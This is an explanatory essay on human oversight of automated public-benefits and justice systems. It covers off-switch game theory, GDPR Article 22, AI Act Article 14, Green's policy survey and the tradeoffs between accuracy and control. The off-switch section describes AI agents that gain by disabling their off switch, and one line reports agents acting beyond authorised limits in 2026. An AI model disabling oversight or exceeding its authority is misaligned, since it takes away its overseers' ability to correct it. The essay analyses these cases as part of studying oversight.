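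Stone and Mittelstadt give further reasons why belief in legitimacy is a poor guide to legitimacy. People get used to institutions they deal with every day and stop questioning them, software looks objective, and vendors keep its workings secret. A poll showing wide support for police use of facial recognition wouldn't refute someone who calls it illegitimate, because her claim isn't about public opinion.

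People can also distrust a system that serves them well. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents in 2018 and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. If legitimacy requires equal influence, the residents may have had every right to make that choice, but their preference didn't make it safe. Agencies still have a practical reason to care whether people think a system is legitimate. People are less willing to cooperate with a system they think illegitimate, and that belief can help campaigners force an agency to change or abandon it.

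## Is control good only as a means?

Two benefits agencies receive identical sets of 10,000 claims and issue identical decisions. One has an open system, in which an official can override any decision before payment. The other has a sealed system, which nobody can change or stop until the year is over. The officials with the open system never use their power during the year, and every claimant gets the same letter and the same payment as her counterpart at the other agency. Was the open system any better?

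Someone who says yes could mean that the officials might have needed the override, which makes control valuable as a means, like a smoke alarm in a house that never caught fire. Or she could mean that having the override was good for the officials whether or not they might have needed it, in which case control has final value.

### Insurance against mistaken aims

A homeowner whose house didn't burn down still had good reason to buy insurance, because she couldn't know in advance that it wouldn't. Likewise, the open agency's override was worth having if there was a real chance that the software would do something nobody wanted.

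In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can harm its owner even when it works perfectly, if it has been given the wrong aim. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people can't efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that they have given it the aim they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

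Wiener thought people need feedback on a machine's effects as well as a way to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has working muscles but falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. A factory owner who can stop the machines but has no sales figures similarly lacks feedback.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of a similar problem. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it can only assign probabilities to what that might be.

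To put invented numbers on this, suppose that software is about to send out a batch of repayment demands. There is an 80% chance that the department really wants them sent, in which case sending them is worth +10. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't, perhaps because many of the letters would go to people it meant to spare, and then sending them is worth −30. The three options have these average values:

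- Sending the demands at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2
- Doing nothing: 0
- Waiting for an overseer who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The override raises the average result by 6, even though the overseer would approve the letters four times out of five. An override may therefore have been well worth having even if nobody has used it yet.

Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the letters should go out. Waiting for her is then worth

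0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−30) = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 only when e is below about 0.43. An overseer who decides by coin toss brings the average down to 1, so the department would do better to send the letters without asking her.

Real overseers usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If H is now the share of bad actions they block and F the share of good actions they block, the average becomes 2 + 6H − 8F. If the three review teams from the earlier example kept their rates here, Team A would raise the average from 2 to 4, while Team B would lower it to 1.2 and Team C to 0.9, so only Team A would be worth waiting for.

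Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision if she always chooses what is best for her. If the action could be either good or bad, the robot does strictly better by waiting, even when one of those possibilities is very unlikely. But a robot programmed to treat its aim as certain gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the human errs, so it does better by disabling the off switch. In that case, the designers have mistakenly made the robot more certain than the evidence supports. If they make it too uncertain, it will choose badly and be of little use.

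Sometimes the robot has good reason to be nearly certain, and the human often errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

AI agents acted outside their authorised limits in 2026, so the risk that a system will do something its operators never wanted is more than theoretical.

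### What the model assumes

The model covers a single decision and assigns no penalty to asking the human. In an agency, asking takes staff time and delays payments. If each review lowered the payoff by 3 on the same scale, asking would be worthwhile only if the overseer erred less than about 21% of the time. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might do better by disabling its off switch, learning what it needs, and then deciding.

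The fixed error rate e is also a simplification, because in the original paper the human errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

The robot also has to understand the answer correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Rob, an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. But if the phone line is noisy and Rob mishears her yes or no more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking. Neth adds that an AI agent built to give extra weight to the worst case might avoid information that could mislead it, and so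 might not ask.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Each combination is equally likely:

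| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result of doing so is −1. Insisting on a veto over everything therefore lowers the average payoff, even though the user makes no errors in this example. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can sometimes mean that the assistant asks less often under the best plan.

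These results weaken the case for asking a person every time more than the case for having an override at all. In every version of the game, the designers have succeeded in building a machine whose only aim is the human's good. Wiener worried that designers might fail to build such a machine. If an agency isn't sure what its vendor has built, it has a reason to keep an override, and that reason is not part of the game.

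### When everybody knows the decisions are right

The override is worth less as the aim becomes more certain. If the chance that the department wants the letters sent rises from 80% to 99%, sending them at once is worth 9.6 and asking a perfect overseer is worth 9.9. The override then adds only 0.3, and an overseer who errs more than about 3% of the time is worse than sending the letters at once. If the chance is 100%, the override adds nothing.

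Suppose everyone at both agencies knows in January that all of the year's decisions will be factually correct, lawful and fair. Suppose also that the override has no useful side effects, such as keeping the officials in practice or making the vendor more careful. Many people would still prefer the open system.

This preference may not be good evidence of final value. Nobody has ever dealt with an agency that was known to be infallible, so people who try to imagine one may go on worrying about mistakes that the story rules out. Someone who had lived through a house fire might want a smoke alarm in a concrete bunker. (The claimants' freedom from unchecked power is a different matter, since an official's override doesn't give them any check on the agency.)

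The dignity argument for human judges applies even when a machine decides correctly. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) holds that a machine's decision about someone's life or liberty can be an injustice even if human experts agree with it, because no moral agent takes responsibility for it.

To own a decision, an official must consider the case, and she may also need the power to override the decision. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but the person who fasts could have eaten. In the same way, an official who could override a decision but reads the case and lets it stand has accepted it. Her colleague at the sealed agency can read the same file and agree completely, but the decision will go out whatever she thinks.

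So an override can matter even if no one ever uses it, as part of a person taking responsibility for a decision. In the opening story, this would favour the open agency only if its officials had read the files, and mostly in cases much more serious than a late payment.

### Self-control and control over others

Writers on AI usually treat control as a way to keep people safe. Some philosophers of technology think it can also be good or bad in itself, depending on who controls what. Their clearest example of good control is self-control. The Stoics counted it as part of virtue, and Kant wrote that it seems to belong to a person's inner worth. Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment, such as taking part in politics and holding property, among the ten capabilities that make up a dignified life. People also admire a violinist's control of her instrument without asking what it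 is for.

Controlling a piece of software could be a kind of self-control if the software is an extension of its user. She gives it her own goals and acts through it, much as someone with a poor memory may think with the help of a notebook. Groups can do this too, so a hospital that runs its wards partly through software exercises self-control when it controls that software, and a military unit that loses control of its weapons shows a failing in itself, apart from any damage the weapons do. On this view, the open agency has a self-control that the sealed one lacks, because it still controls what it does in its own name.

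This view is weakest when it moves from people to organisations. A person's control over her own life plausibly matters for its own sake because she matters for her own sake. But a hospital exists for its patients, and it is hard to see why its control over itself should matter apart from them. A protection racket can also have a great deal of control over itself, and this does not seem to make it any better.

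A public agency may have a stronger case than a hospital for valuing control as more than a means. If citizens govern themselves partly through their agencies, an agency's control over its software could be part of that self-government, and so valuable as part of something good rather than as a means to it. But the value would then belong to the citizens, and the agency would share in it only as long as it is accountable to them.

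Self-control can also involve giving up the power to override. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gave up control for an hour because he had good command of himself beforehand. An agency would be doing something similar if it locked its payment rules for the six weeks before an election so that no minister could use them to buy votes.

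On this view, control over other people is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. Wiener also compared the control of machines with slavery. He saw a contradiction in slaveholders' wish for slaves who were both clever and obedient, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

The philosophers who hold this view extend it to things that represent people. A lifelike robot woman who must obey every order may have no mind and be unable to suffer, but they think her situation still represents something wrong. This creates a dilemma, because leaving such a robot uncontrolled could be dangerous. They advise builders to avoid making robots look human unless there is a strong reason to, as there may be for robots used in therapy for autistic children.

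Critics have made two objections. One is that hardly anybody wants complete control over another person or a machine. Even a jealous husband who wants to choose his wife's friends doesn't want to control how often she blinks, and complete control over an AI system would defeat the purpose of having one. The view should therefore be about considerable rather than complete control.

The other objection is that considerable control over people is often acceptable and sometimes a duty. Teachers, employers and heads of research teams have such control within the limits of their roles. An employer may check that you do your work, but not how you pray. People who think control over others is generally bad have accepted an exception for parents of small children, and say that this control becomes harder to justify as the children grow up.

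That exception suggests that control over people is wrong when it goes beyond what the controller's role justifies, or when it overrides someone able to run her own life. If so, a robot that represents a controlled person doesn't necessarily represent a wrong.

The worry about symbols hardly applies to benefits software, which doesn't look like a person, but the software does affect people. An agency that can change a woman's payment to the pound, at an hour's notice, controls its software and therefore its own actions, and it also has some control over her. It may use that power to check her income, since that is its job. If it used the power to make her leave a boyfriend it disapproved of, its excellent control of the software would be no credit to it.

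### Control in bad hands

If control were good for its own sake in all circumstances, it would add something good even when people misused it. Suppose an official can release 40 wrongly stopped claims, 20 from her compatriots and 20 from foreigners. She releases only her compatriots' claims, although she knows the others were wrongly stopped too.

Each of her overrides is correct, and she has cut the number of errors in half. It would be perverse to say the 20 families should have gone without their money to keep things equal. Still, what she did was wrong, and she could do it only because she had a precise and reliable override. It seems odd to count her precision as a small good that partly offsets the wrong, since the same precision both helped the 20 families and let her sort families by nationality.

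In the engineers' sense, the official controlled the system very well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists fitting intentions among the requirements for an effective overseer, and the official lacked them. That is a sensible standard for choosing overseers. But adding it to the definition of control wouldn't show that control is always good, because it would only exclude bad controllers by definition.

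A harder case is a dictator whose software decides who may travel, work or hold a bank account. He can see every decision, reverse any of them in seconds and rewrite the rules whenever he likes, so the system is fully controllable.

The dictator's control does enormous harm, but that doesn't settle whether it has final value, since a good thing can have terrible effects. A fairer test holds the harm fixed by comparing his country with another where the same software imposes the same bans on the same people, but the dictator has lost the power to change anything. The test must also assume that the first dictator will never repent and lift the bans, because that possibility would bring back the insurance argument. Is the first country then better in any respect because somebody there is in control?

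It is hard to find anything good in his control after that. Kant wrote that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more abominable as well as more dangerous. The same seems true of the dictator's control, since a dictator who could easily end the bans but doesn't is, if anything, worse than one who can't.

Perfect control at the top also takes control away from everyone below. A dictator who rules through clerks depends on them to carry out his orders, and a clerk can delay an arrest or lose a file.

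The off-switch game offers no protection against any of this, because it defines success as whatever is best for the person holding the switch. If that person is a tyrant, the ideal machine defers to him. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for machines that must serve more than one person.

In the last case, the controller means no harm. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a person in a self-driving car on a motorway who tells it to stop. The car obeys at once, in the middle of the road, and causes a crash. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless cars sometimes have to avoid an accident with no time to consult anyone. Even a sincere command will often come too late then or make things worse.

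If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues propose, a car like this gives her less control than one that pulled over at the next safe place, because she wanted to stop safely. That may be right about the motorway, but the argument is dangerous to use freely, because an agency could ignore everything a claimant asks for and say that it was serving what she really wanted.

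A safer answer is that her command has some weight because it is hers, but the other drivers' lives have much more. The manufacturer can also tell her before she sets off that "stop" means "stop at the next safe place", so that she knows what she controls.

The motorway case is compatible with control having final value, because something can be good for its own sake and still be outweighed by something more important. The tyrant is a bigger problem, because his control seems to be no good at all, rather than a good that the harm outweighs.

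### Whose control, and over what

A defender of the view that control has final value can answer that this value is conditional. Most people think that enjoyment is good for its own sake, but few would say so of a torturer's enjoyment of his work. Control might likewise be good for its own sake when the people who have it act within their authority and for decent purposes, and worthless or worse when they don't.

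An obvious objection is that if control is good only alongside authority and decent purposes, then those may be what is good, and control may add nothing of its own. We can test this by keeping the authority and the purposes and removing the control. Suppose that both of our two agencies have a proper mandate and the right rules, and that the rules stay in force all year. At the open agency they stay because people who could change them choose to keep them, while at the sealed agency they stay because nobody can change them.

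Officials who can override an automated payment system are still governing, rather than just living with a decision they made once. People who care about self-government have a reason to value that power regardless of its results. But its value in itself is probably small in any one year of routine payments. If keeping the power meant that one more family wrongly lost its rent money, it would be hard to justify to that family. The value is likely to be greater where citizens would otherwise lose control of an important law for decades, or where the decision is about someone's liberty.

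This value depends on the institution using the software, not on the software itself. The same program, with the same release button, would be equally controllable in the open agency and in the dictator's ministry, but the worth of that control would be completely different. An engineer can test controllability in a laboratory, but to learn whether the control has any value beyond its results, someone would have to find out who at the agency has the password, who gave it to them, and what they are forbidden to use it for.

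## What laws require

The law partly determines who at an agency may hold the password to an automated system and what they may do with it. Most legal rules about human control either restrict decisions made without human involvement or require that a person be able to step in. An agency can comply with one kind of rule and still break the other.

### Article 22 and the person who takes part

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping their benefits clearly does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly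 consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public agency will usually rely on a statute instead, which must then provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

The scope of Article 22 depends heavily on the word "solely". If a caseworker at the invented agency must sign every stop, and signs all 800 in an afternoon without opening a file, a person has still taken part, so Article 22 read literally would not apply. Regulators have tried to close this loophole. Green quotes 2018 guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities insist that oversight be more than "a token gesture". In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned that Article 22 still covers a decision that somebody has merely "rubber-stamped".

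Both bodies also warn that if people agree with the software too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. This makes the override rate a kind of legal evidence, but a poor one. The invented agency's Teams A and B had the same override rate, although only Team A could tell wrong stops from right ones.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness. A person refused by a lender asked how their score had been calculated. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held (C-634/21) that, as Baum and Laux put it, producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. It does so when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise,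 the court reasoned, SCHUFA would escape the rules because it didn't decide, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Lenders have more reason to follow an accurate score than an inaccurate one, so an accurate score is more likely to count. This is reasonable because a person refused a loan needs an explanation whether or not the score is accurate. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody complains.

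In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. In October 2026 the Council announced its agreed position on the data protection amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree on a text.

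### Article 14 and the person who can step in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and bring the system to a safe halt. Article 26 requires an agency that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

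The caseworker who signed 800 stops without reading them took part in every decision but didn't oversee any. An agency whose software stops claims by itself, but whose trained staff can see why and release the money the same day, comes much closer to meeting Article 14. But because nobody takes part in most of its decisions, it would need a statute that authorises them under Article 22. Baum and Laux write that Article 22 is widely read as requiring a human "gate", but argue that Article 14 requires a human "switch" who is ready and able to intervene. When both laws apply, an agency must comply with both.

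Article 14 is the better of the two rules because it covers what the overseer can do as well as whether she is there. But it requires only that the system enable her to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. An agency might well comply even if its overseers had good screens and training but performed like Team B.

None of this binds benefits agencies yet. The original Act would have applied Article 14 to their software from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and national authorities had been slow to set up supervision.

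| High-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Software for listed uses, such as benefits eligibility | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters most to an agency that already has its software. If the system is in use before the new rules apply and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, the agency has until August 2030 to comply. A significant redesign brings the duty forward. This could have the unintended effect of encouraging an agency to put off properly repairing a faulty system.

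The 2026 amendments don't change the text of Articles 14 and 26, but they weaken a related duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now organisations must take measures to support staff in learning about it, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments also instruct the Commission to specify where AI in regulated products, a group that excludes benefits software, may follow other EU safety laws instead of parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14. Those laws must protect people at least as well.

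### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so under the law's wording, token human approval no longer keeps a decision out of that category. Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful.

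The same Act, however, permits most solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. That rule would cover most disability benefit claims but few claims for help with rent.

Canada requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, which must rate each system from level I, for brief effects that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for irreversible ones. At the two lower levels, software may decide alone. At the two upper levels, according to the 2021 text that Green quotes, the process must include "specific human intervention points" and a human must make the final decision. Later revisions kept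 the requirement for a human final decision. Reversibility is a sensible measure, but at the upper levels the directive relies on a human approver, who can sign without reviewing the case.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies were also to offer people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for a particular system.

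### State v. Loomis

Judges have also cited human control as a reason to allow the use of an automated system. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing court had seen a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the vendor kept its formula secret.

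In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that courts could consider COMPAS scores as long as judges used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It also ordered that future reports include warnings about the tool. The court accepted that the judge would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. Indiana's supreme court had reasoned similarly in *Malenchik v. State* (2010).

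Green thinks the Wisconsin ruling contradicts itself. A score is useless if judges may use it only when they would have imposed the same sentence anyway. But it can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and then the court's concerns about errors, bias and due process apply again.

The court's instruction that a risk score may "inform but not determine" a decision is coherent, because evidence can tip a close case without being enough to decide any case alone, as a character reference sometimes does. But the instruction works only if the judge can tell how much the score has influenced her, and Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score without noticing that they did so. A defendant can also hardly show that a score is wrong when its workings are secret, even if the judge has the power to override it.

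### Green's survey of 41 policies

*Loomis* is one of 41 laws, official guidelines, court rulings and manuals about government algorithms that Green collected and sorted by what they require of people:

| Approach | Number | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Enacted and proposed laws, from the GDPR to laws in Kenya and Brazil |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Mostly documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare |
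| Ask for "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Mostly guidance, plus a Washington State law on facial recognition |

One flaw Green finds in these policies is that they assume people can oversee the software effectively, which most of the evidence contradicts. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision. When officials have discretion to override the software, their overrides often make decisions worse. None of the policies that require meaningful human involvement defines it, and the remedies they usually propose can backfire. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made it harder for them to notice its mistakes.

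The child protection trials that came after Green's survey are more encouraging, and Green had already acknowledged that Allegheny County's staff caught many wrong scores. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping, but lawmakers did write the oversight rules without checking whether the overseers they had in mind could do the job.

The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt and their owners harder to blame. Austria's employment service praised the precision of the algorithm it used to sort job seekers, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief had admitted that the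 software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to buy a tool with that record. Green concludes that even perfect overseers would not solve this problem, because by correcting errors they would make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use the system at all.

### The burden of asking for review

Twelve of the laws in the survey give people a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. As Green points out, this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. They have to know that software made the decision and that they can object, and then find the time to do it, and the harm continues while they wait for a human to intervene.

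If one in ten of the 400 people whose claims were wrongly stopped asks for a review, even a reviewer who never errs will release only 40 claims and leave 360 people without their money. The share of errors a reviewer corrects can't exceed the share of wronged people who ask for a review.

One advantage of review on request is that people who ask for it tend to bring something the software didn't have, such as the right payslip, which is when overrides work best. The right is worth having, but it's a weak safeguard on its own. In the EU, Article 22 also prohibits some automated decisions outright, so an organisation can be in breach before anybody complains. Britain has dropped that prohibition for most decisions and now relies much more on people knowing and using their rights.

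A legislature can make it easier for people to contest decisions without requiring officials to review every one. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. A recipient may still have to ask for the hearing, but her payments continue in the meantime, which gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. This works better for current recipients than for new applicants, who have no payments to continue. The law could also require an agency that loses one review to check other claims for the same error.

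### Approving the system before it decides

Green would move the main safeguard from the official who checks each decision to the institution that chooses the software. An agency would have to complete two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. Some uses are out of the question however accurate the software is, and Green would put police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how far the decision calls for discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which means that rigorous tests support it and outsiders can inspect it:

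| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

Calculating an award from a payslip would belong on the left of this table, and deciding whether to excuse a missed deadline because someone's father was dying would belong on the right.

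If an agency wants people to work with an algorithm, it must also show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who will use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Human oversight would be presumed ineffective until somebody shows that it works.

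In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report in public before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

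### The case for checking individual decisions

However carefully an agency tests and approves its software in advance, some decisions will be wrong, for example because a scanner smudged a payslip, and somebody has to be able to correct them. Green advises improving or abandoning an algorithm that needs many overrides. That is good advice when the software reads every monthly payslip as weekly, but it doesn't help with a fact so unusual that nobody could have designed for it, or with a system that is right 99% of the time but is about to evict somebody by mistake.

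Institutions can also fail, sometimes deliberately. The officials behind Robodebt wanted the savings and would presumably have written a confident justification. Public review might have exposed the legal warnings of 2014, but a majority that approved of chasing welfare debts could still have voted for the scheme. An independent person with the power to cancel an individual false debt protects the recipient even when voters and the minister oppose the recipient.

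Green doesn't want to abolish individual oversight, so the dispute is largely about who has to prove what. The presumption that oversight fails seems right when an official wants to replace the software's forecast with her own, but it is too strict when she has a document showing that the software used the wrong income. An agency should be able to let her act on that document without first running an experiment, though it should need one before telling the public that her presence makes the system safe.

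Whether Green's scheme would work better is still mostly a matter of argument. Green found in 2022 that no existing policy required agencies to test how people and software perform together before launch, or to obtain public approval. Later European law covers part of the scheme's first stage. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and to describe their plans for human oversight, but not to show that those plans work. The European Union has since reduced the work involved by letting them reuse parts of their data protection assessments.

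Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish their impact assessments. Under the directive's original terms, systems at level IV, the highest impact level, also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

Cambridge's ordinance is the closest of these to Green's second stage, but it covers surveillance technology rather than benefits. It shows that a city can require its departments to seek approval by vote before they use a technology. To find out whether this reduces wrongful decisions, someone would have to compare errors and complaints in places that require such a vote with those in similar places that don't.

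## Weighing control against accuracy and fairness

A city council choosing new benefits software may find that the most accurate system is also the hardest to control. Before deciding how much accuracy to give up for control, the councillors should check that they aren't counting the same benefit twice.

### Counting the same benefit twice

In the invented agency, the software makes 500 errors alone and 340 once Team A, the best of the three review teams, has checked its stops. Suppose the council records the 340 errors and then gives the agency extra points because its staff can override the software. If overrides matter only because they correct errors, the council has counted the same 160 corrections twice. The same problem arises with fairness, because when caseworkers narrow a gap between groups, figures taken after review already include the improvement. Anyone who values control only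 as a means to accuracy and fairness should therefore measure the combined results of the staff and the software, and give control no separate score.

Such a joint measurement can still miss rare disasters if its figures come from one ordinary year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty update wrongly stops 5,000 payments, and that staff who can shut the system down would prevent 4,000 of those stops. The off switch then prevents an average of 80 wrong stops a year, though none in most years. The council should include those 80 in its estimate of accuracy.

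Accuracy figures also don't show how much human work a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A council that looked only at accuracy would treat the two as equal, although one needs about a third more review.

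Control needs to be weighed against accuracy and fairness only if it also matters for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated process. Correcting errors and taking over in a breakdown belong in a joint measurement of the person and the system. But a person may also be there to give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, answer for the result, or slow things down. A regulator could want a person in the process for those reasons even if that made the system less accurate.

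The arguments from responsibility and legitimacy leave two things to weigh: someone at the agency should be able to explain a decision and correct it when a claimant proves it wrong, and the people with authority over the rules should be able to change them. If control is also valuable for its own sake, that would give it more weight, though probably not much more in routine payments.

These reasons can overlap too. A caseworker who looks at a payslip and releases the money is both answering for the agency's mistake and treating the claimant with respect. Crootof and colleagues describe a modest version of the dignity argument, in which a person protects dignity by considering individual circumstances or by letting people contest the decision. A council that accepted this version and scored dignity, individual attention and contestability separately would be counting the same thing three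 times.

### Better software makes overrides more costly

Team A reverses 60% of wrong stops and 20% of right ones. When half of the 800 stops are wrong, its work removes 160 errors. Real systems have been that bad. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud and to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, and that 44% were wrong even when a human reviewer took part. (The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers achieved.)

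Better software turns this gain into a loss, as in the earlier example with 80 wrong stops. If the agency uses still better software on a larger caseload, so that only 40 of the 800 stops are wrong, Team A corrects 24 of those but also reverses 152 of the 760 right ones, for a net increase of 128 errors.

With H and F as before, for the shares of wrong and right stops that the team reverses, overrides stop reducing errors when the share of wrong stops falls below

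F / (H + F) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

If a wrongful stop counts k times as much as a wrongful payment, the break-even point becomes F / (kH + F). When k is 5, the break-even point is 0.2 / 3.2, or 6.25%.

| Share of the 800 stops that are wrong | Wrong stops reversed | Right stops reversed | Change in errors | Change in harm if a wrongful stop counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 80 | −160 | −1,120 |
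| 25% | 120 | 120 | 0 | −480 |
| 6.25% | 30 | 150 | +120 | 0 |
| 5% | 24 | 152 | +128 | +32 |

If overseers' skill stays fixed, human control therefore reduces accuracy by more as systems improve. Giving extra weight to wrongful stops delays the point at which overrides do more harm than good, but a good enough system will still reach it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more general model. A person has her own information and receives a recommendation from an AI. The recommendation helps her to the extent that it gives her new information, and harms her to the extent that she misuses it. The misuse studied in the paper is double-counting. If the software flagged a claim because of an odd payslip, and the caseworker also finds that payslip odd, she may think she has two pieces of evidence when she has one.

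How much harm this does depends on how much her information overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, she and the AI do better together until the AI becomes very good. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, she should never combine her information with the AI's, and the agency should switch straight from people alone to AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving while people get no better at using it.

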